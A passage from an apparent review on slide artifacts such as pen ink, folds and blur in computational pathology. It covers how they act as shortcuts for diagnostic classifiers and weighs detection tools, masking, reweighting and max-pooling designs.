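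Retraining without the artifact measures how well a model can classify the slides from what remains, but it doesn't show whether the original model relied on the artifact. If a collection has ink on every tumour slide and on no benign slide, a model could reach an AUC of 1.0 from the ink alone. A second model, trained and tested on the same slides without ink, might reach 0.98 from the tissue. The small difference would make the ink look unimportant, even though the first model would perform at chance on unmarked slides. Testing the first model on the slides with the ink erased would reveal its reliance on the ink.

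Sun and colleagues' retrained prostate model has the same limit. Its nearly unchanged AUC shows that the PANDA slides contain enough information besides blur to classify them, but it is weaker evidence about how much the original model used blur.

### Finding ink and other artifacts

All three experiments require someone to locate the artifact first. For ink, a simple colour rule goes a long way. Schreiber, Denholm and colleagues (2023), in *Rapid Artefact Removal and H&E-Stained Tissue Segmentation*, calculate a score for each pixel from its red, green and blue values, each between 0 and 1:

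score = max(R − G, 0) × max(B − G, 0)

Stained tissue has more red and more blue than green, so the score multiplies a pixel's excess of red over green by its excess of blue over green. A pink pixel with red, green and blue values of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.7 scores 0.4 × 0.3, or 0.12. Black and grey pixels score 0 because their three values are equal, and a blue ink pixel with values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.8 scores 0 because it has less red than green. Otsu's method then sets the cut-off.

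The researchers hand-picked 30 slides of the small intestine, half with pen marks and half with scanning artifacts such as dark blobs and stray text. Their rule kept the tissue on all 30 and removed every artifact from 29. The exception was a slide with pink ink, which is the same colour as eosin. Otsu's method applied to brightness, a common default, fully cleaned none of them. One observer judged the results by eye. The rule also can't help with folds or blur, since folded and blurred tissue is still pink and purple.

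Neural networks can learn shapes as well as colours. Maleki and colleagues trained several to outline ink on TCGA slides, and the best had an F1 score of 0.945, compared with 0.731 for a method based on colour thresholds. They split the tiles at random into training and test sets, so parts of one pen stroke could appear in both, which probably inflated the network's score. The reported F1 score is also inconsistent with their Jaccard index (the area two outlines share divided by the total area they cover) of 0.835, which corresponds to an F1 score of about 0.91.

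Lucassen and colleagues kept each patient's slides in a single data split. Their network outlined ink with a Dice score of 0.912, but only eight test slides had ink. It reported ink on eight of the 32 slides without any. Five of these false detections were tiny, and the other three were clear mistakes. The things it mistook for ink included a large dust particle, a printed symbol and the thick outer layer of skin from a palm or sole.

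HistoQC, an open-source tool from 2019, checks for a wider range of faults, including bubbles, slide edges, blur and pen marks, by analysing pixel values without deep learning. According to *The Pathologist*, a trade magazine, two pathologists found its output suitable for computer analysis in over 95% of 450 TCGA slides. *GrandQC* cites a test on 49 slides with hand-drawn outlines, in which HistoQC's F1 score was only 0.54. Both results can be right, because a slide can be fit for analysis even if the software has outlined its bubbles badly.

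Later tools use neural networks to label each pixel. *Quality control of whole-slide images through multi-class semantic segmentation of artifacts* (Smit, Ciompi and colleagues, 2021) reports an average Dice score of 0.91 over six types of artifact. *GrandQC* criticizes the tool for having no external validation, although Smit and colleagues mention an external test set.

GrandQC, which is free for research, combines two networks. One finds the tissue in a small copy of the slide, and the other sorts the tissue into clean areas, folds, pen marks, blur, bubbles or slide edges, and dark spots or foreign objects. It takes less than a minute per slide. Its Dice score for clean tissue was between 0.919 and 0.938, depending on the magnification. A technician made the artifacts on purpose to get enough examples of each, using tissue from a single department, so the score may not hold exactly for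 artifacts that arise in routine work.

GrandQC finds artifacts more reliably than it classifies them. In that test, it labelled about a quarter of the area of dark spots and foreign objects as bubbles or slide edges, apparently because the threads the technician had used looked like the rim of a bubble. These errors hardly matter when the goal is to exclude every artifact, but a test meant to remove only bubbles would also remove some threads.

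In *GrandQC adaptation as an artificial intelligence tool for quantitative artifact detection*, Borrecho, Nina and colleagues (2026) ran the tool on all 544 biopsy slides that a Portuguese laboratory scanned in one day. The median slide had artifacts on 1.46% of its tissue, mostly dark spots and blur. The researchers checked by eye that the tool's artifact outlines made sense but didn't remeasure their accuracy. They also didn't break the figures down by diagnosis, so the survey can't show whether any of these artifacts could act as a shortcut.

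### Redrawing the tissue under the ink

A mask makes the classifier ignore an area, but some researchers instead try to restore the tissue beneath the ink. Maleki and colleagues describe a three-step system by Ali and others, in which one network identifies tiles with ink, another locates the marks, and a generative network, CycleGAN, redraws the tile without them. Like the frozen-to-paraffin converters, CycleGAN learns from separate collections of tiles, not matched pairs.

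The less light the ink lets through, the less of the restored image comes from the actual tissue. If a pale ink passes 40% of red light and the tissue under it passes 80%, the scanner records 32%, and dividing by 0.4 recovers the tissue's value. If the ink passes only 1%, the scanner records 0.8% for that tissue and 0.4% for tissue half as bright, which are levels 2 and 1 on a scale from 0 to 255. That leaves almost nothing to distinguish a nucleus from the material around it, so the network has to fill in what such tissue usually looks like.

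That guess can be biased. Because pathologists put ink beside tumours, inked tiles contain more tumour than the average tile. If the clean tiles used for training come mostly from normal tissue, the network can make its output more convincing by replacing tumour cells with normal ones. (Frozen-to-paraffin conversion carries a similar risk.) If the diagnosis then changes from tumour to benign, nobody can tell whether it changed because the ink was removed or because the tumour was.

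A researcher can measure the eraser's own effect by drawing ink on clean tiles, erasing it, and running the diagnostic model on both the original and restored tiles. If the predictions for the two versions of a tile often differ, the eraser is unfit for a removal test, even if its images look realistic.

Better still, a researcher could scan the marked slide, wipe the glass and scan it again, so that the second image shows the real tissue under the ink. Some archives have wiped slides before scanning them, including one collection used in *Automated quality assessment of large digitised histology cohorts by artificial intelligence* (Haghighat, Browning and colleagues, 2022), but a removal test also needs a scan from before the wiping. The two scans might differ slightly in focus, so the researcher should also scan some unmarked slides twice to measure how much the predictions vary when no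 ink is removed.

### Diagnostic models before and after cleaning

There are more tools for finding artifacts than studies of how removing them affects diagnosis. *The Effect of Quality Control on Accuracy of Digital Pathology Image Analysis* (Wright, Dunn and colleagues, 2021) is devoted to this question. Borrecho and colleagues mention in passing that removing tiles with artifacts has raised the AUC from 0.88 to between 0.92 and 0.93 in detecting metastases and classifying lung cancer. If the test slides came from the same source as the training slides, a rise suggests that the artifacts were interfering with the classifier rather than serving as a shortcut. The modest gain that Kothari and colleagues got by excluding folds suggests the same.

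*GrandQC* tested two existing programs that outline tumour and other tissue, one for the colon and one for the lung, on regions of benign tissue. Artifacts caused false tumour detections in 7 of 33 colon regions and 18 of 105 lung regions. (The paper gives the lung figure as 18.1%, but 18 of 105 is 17.1%.) When GrandQC masked the artifacts first, none of these false detections remained.

The false alarms are a real clinical problem, and masking evidently prevents them. The result is weaker as a test of the programs, because a program can't report a tumour in an area it never classifies, so masking every pixel would also have removed every false alarm. Because the experiment used only benign regions, it also can't show whether the artifacts pushed predictions towards "tumour" or caused errors in both directions.

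The researchers blurred part of each of 247 regions with tumours. Masking the blur improved the tumour outlines significantly. The paper acknowledges that masking doesn't help a program detect what the blur has hidden. Tumours in masked areas will be missed unless someone looks at them, and the paper suggests that the software should alert a pathologist when a large area is affected.

A third test ran a program that identifies single cells on 200 slides of colorectal cancer. One of the paper's authors reviewed the output and traced misclassified cells to artifacts, such as a fold that the program had labelled as full of tumour cells when there were none. Masking the artifacts prevented these errors too.

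None of these comparisons used a slide classifier trained on data in which an artifact was correlated with the diagnosis, so they support cleaning as a way to reduce errors but provide little evidence about shortcuts.

### Holes, lost tissue and uneven filters

Removing ink from a slide image can leave the shortcut in place. If a pathologist drew a line around a tumour and software turns the line white, a white ring remains, and only marked slides have one. In the invented collection with ink on 30% of tumour slides and 3% of benign ones, the rule "ring means tumour" has an AUC of 0.635, the same as the rule "ink means tumour" had before the ink was removed.

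A model's design determines whether it can use the ring. A network that takes small tiles as input would receive some partly white tiles from the middle of solid tissue. Discarding every tile that touches the ink avoids this, and a model that averages the remaining tiles has no information about where the gap was. A model that uses the tiles' positions could still detect a missing loop.

To check for such leaks, a researcher can train a small network on the masks alone, with all the tissue blanked out. If it predicts the diagnosis better than chance, the holes carry information. The researcher can then cut holes of the same shapes into unmarked slides until they are equally common in both classes. Cutting matching holes in unmarked slides also provides a control for a removal test, since some of any change in the predictions may come from losing tissue rather than ink.

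Masking artifacts can also remove tumour tissue. GrandQC at first classified melanin, the dark pigment in many melanomas, as air bubbles. The developers added pigmented melanomas to the training slides, but the error persists in some heavily pigmented melanomas of the eye, so *GrandQC* recommends ignoring the bubble category there. Applying every mask automatically would be most likely to delete the darkest tumours. Lucassen and colleagues' model misclassified thick skin as ink, which could cause similar losses in a study of melanomas on the palms and soles.

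Maleki and colleagues infer that discarding inked tissue generally does no harm, based on where pathologists put their marks. That is plausible when the mark is an arrow, but a line drawn tightly around a small tumour may cover the tumour's edge.

Discarding whole slides can also turn the hospital into a cue for the diagnosis. In the earlier example, two hospitals each contribute 250 tumour slides and 250 benign ones, so the hospital doesn't predict the diagnosis. Suppose one hospital's tumour slides are large surgical sections with many folds, and a quality filter rejects half of them. Two-thirds of the remaining tumour slides now come from the other hospital, compared with half of the benign slides, so the hospital predicts the diagnosis with an AUC of 0.58.

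Quality filters reject more material from some collections than from others. GrandQC found large differences in artifact content between 19 pathology departments. Haghighat and colleagues developed software that rates whether slides are usable. They found that the usable share varied between collections and that ink accounted for many of the areas the software rejected in TCGA. Where pathologists mainly mark tumours, a filter that rejects ink will reject more tumour than benign tissue.

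The free artifact masks for TCGA cover only the paraffin slides, while nearly all the normal slides are frozen. If a researcher used the masks to cut artifacts out of the paraffin slides and left the frozen slides alone, the holes would give a classifier another cue for predicting tumour.

A filter also limits a test score to the slides it accepts. If it rejects 50 of 500 tumour slides and the model detects 90% of the rest, the model has found 405 of the 500, or 81%. Developers should therefore report how many slides the filter rejected, by diagnosis and by hospital. The cut-off also depends partly on local judgement. Borrecho and colleagues class a slide as severely affected if artifacts cover more than 10% of its tissue, but they warn that other laboratories should expect to adapt this figure.

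### Balancing the classes and adding artifacts to both

Instead of deleting the artifact, a developer can break its link with the diagnosis. In the invented ink collection, discarding 139 of the 150 inked tumour slides would leave ink on about 3% of each class, but would lose more than a quarter of the tumour slides. Weighting the slides achieves the same balance without discarding any. If each inked tumour slide counts as 0.1 of a slide in training and each unmarked one as about 1.39, the tumour class still has a total weight of 500, and inked slides make up 3% of it.

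Reweighting cannot balance a dataset if one category has no slides. TCGA has hardly any normal paraffin slides, so a developer who wants to balance preparation types between tumour and normal tissue has to find some elsewhere or drop the paraffin tumours. Scoring each preparation separately, as Wang and colleagues did for gliomas, can show that a model needs repair but doesn't repair it.

Developers can also fill the gaps by copying artifacts onto training slides, but the amount they add to each class matters. If a developer adds ink to a random 30% of all slides in the invented collection, 51% of the tumour slides and 32% of the benign ones will have ink. An inked slide then shows a tumour 61% of the time, down from 91% but still above half. Adding ink to about 28% of the unmarked benign slides and to no tumour slides would bring both classes to 30% and remove the link between ink and tumour.

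Adding ink to training images works only if the network can't tell it from real ink. Otherwise the network can learn to ignore the fake ink and still treat real ink as a sign of tumour. Kohlberger and colleagues had a similar problem when their focus network learned to recognise synthetic blur by its lack of JPEG compression artifacts. While training their ink detector, Lucassen and colleagues cut real pen marks out of the training slides, altered them and pasted them at random locations. The same method could supply ink for training a diagnostic classifier, but success at detecting ink doesn't show that the method would teach a classifier to ignore it. The added ink would also have to appear where real ink does. The effects of freezing would be much harder to add convincingly.

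### Letting the highest-scoring tile decide

The artifact does less harm if the model's design prevents it from using the link. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *From Correlation to Causation*, argue for max-pooling, in which the model scores each tile separately and gives the slide the highest score:

slide score = max(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ)

Adding another tile can raise this maximum but can't lower it. A blurred or inked tile therefore can't count as evidence that the rest of the slide is benign, as it can in an attention model such as the one in the three-tile example.

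A model could still treat an artifact as evidence of a tumour. To rule that out, Liu and colleagues assume that every preparation condition found on tumour slides also occurs on benign ones. If the model gave inked tiles a high score, benign slides with ink would also score high, and training would penalise the error. Their proof also assumes that a slide is positive exactly when at least one tile shows tumour, that a tile's true label depends only on its tissue, and that some setting of the model separates tumour tiles from normal ones. The result extends to features such as fat or muscle if every type of normal tissue found on tumour slides also appears on benign ones.

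They tested the idea on lymph node slides by strengthening the green colour in 20% of the tiles of each normal training slide. In the test set they did this to the tumour slides instead, so a model that had learned to associate green with normal slides would rate the tumour slides as less likely to contain tumour than the normal ones. In a separate experiment they trained models on slides from three hospitals and tested them on slides from two others. The table gives the AUCs for five of the 11 models.

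| Model | How it combines tiles | Green moved to tumour slides | New hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABMIL | Attention | 0.007 | 0.788 |
| Conjunctive pooling | Attention and tile scores | 0.000 | 0.832 |
| mi-Net | Highest tile | 0.805 | 0.507 |
| CausalMIL | Highest tile | 0.808 | 0.510 |
| FocusMIL | Highest tile | 0.868 | 0.872 |

ABMIL, the attention design of Ilse and colleagues, relied almost completely on the green, as its near-zero score shows. The max-pooling models, which use only the highest-scoring tile, barely reacted to the green. But two of them were no better than guessing at new hospitals, because they had memorised individual training tiles. FocusMIL, the researchers' own model, limits how much detail it keeps about each tile and learns from several slides at once. Without the limit on detail, its AUC at new hospitals was also about 0.51, so max-pooling alone evidently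 isn't enough.

The green test also covers only the easier case. It puts the artifact on normal slides, where the arithmetic of max-pooling protects the model, but pen marks usually accompany tumours. Liu and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that their model can learn a condition as a shortcut if it appears often on tumour slides and never on benign ones. They add that attention models would also fail in that case.

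They consider their assumption easy to satisfy, since most multi-hospital collections include both classes from every hospital. The assumption fails when all TCGA slides are pooled, because almost all the paraffin slides show tumours.

Even where it holds, it may not protect against an artifact that is more common in one class than the other. In the invented collection, ink occurs in both classes, but 91% of the inked slides show tumours. If some slides are hard to classify from the tissue alone, a model fits the training labels better by raising the score of inked tiles. The proof rules this out by assuming the best model makes no training errors, which is unrealistic when some tumours look almost normal.

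Max-pooling also doesn't prevent a model from using slide-wide artifacts as a shortcut. Adding a frozen tile can't lower a slide's score, but every tile on a frozen slide is frozen, so a model can lower all their scores by the same amount, including the highest. Max-pooling is therefore most useful against artifacts that cover part of a slide and are more common in benign cases.

With this method, the model learns from only one tile per slide at a time, so training is unstable when tumours are small. Liu and colleagues also note that predicting survival or response to treatment may require context from many tiles.

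### Whether large-scale pretraining helps

The way foundation models are trained gives little reason to expect them to ignore folds and pen marks, even if their training data contain many of both. A common method trains the network to produce similar features for two altered versions of the same tile. If both versions contain ink, the ink helps to match them, so training encourages the network to encode it. Blur may be different if the alterations include it, because the network then has to match a blurred version with a sharp one.

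The existing tests are discouraging. De Jong and colleagues found that the models they examined encoded the medical centre an image came from. Models in the 2026 comparison on images of cells lost accuracy under strong blur, and Sun and colleagues found blur among the concepts in CONCH's features. There seem to be no tests of ink or folds that change only the artifact and compare many recent models.

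Such a test would need to measure the diagnosis as well as the features, because a diagnostic layer may not use everything the features encode. A useful experiment would pass the same tile, with and without ink, through the foundation model and a trained diagnostic classifier, and record any change in the diagnosis. Because many classifiers are built on the same few foundation models, one set of paired tiles could be used to test many of them.

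### Cleaning the slides or training on them as they come

Removing artifacts is most clearly justified for ink, because a classifier has no legitimate use for it. Schreiber and colleagues call excluding pen marks a crucial first step and warn that ink can reveal the correct label during training. Cleaning also prevents some false alarms, as the GrandQC comparison showed. Developers who mask artifacts only when the model is in use don't need to retrain it.

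The argument against removing artifacts from training slides is that hospitals will go on producing folds and blur, so a network trained only on clean tissue will be used on real patients' slides with defects that were absent from its training data. The prostate network in Schömig-Markiefka and colleagues' stress test, trained on high-quality slides, missed tumours even under mild blur. The cleanest of the 19 collections in *GrandQC* was a research set prepared with unusual care, which the paper says doesn't represent routine practice. A model that does well on such slides may do much worse elsewhere.

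Training on unedited slides could make a model more tolerant of artifacts, but only if they are spread evenly across the classes. Otherwise, the model also learns to use them as a shortcut. Training can't recover tissue hidden by a fold or a thick pen line, so some slides will always need a second scan or a fresh section.

The better choice probably differs by artifact. A developer can exclude ink from every slide, keep mild blur and small folds in training after checking that both classes have similar amounts, and send badly affected slides back to the laboratory. The same steps should apply in the clinic as in training, because a model trained on masked slides has not learned to handle unmasked ones. The test set should include some slides with no artifacts removed, whichever slides the developer trains on.
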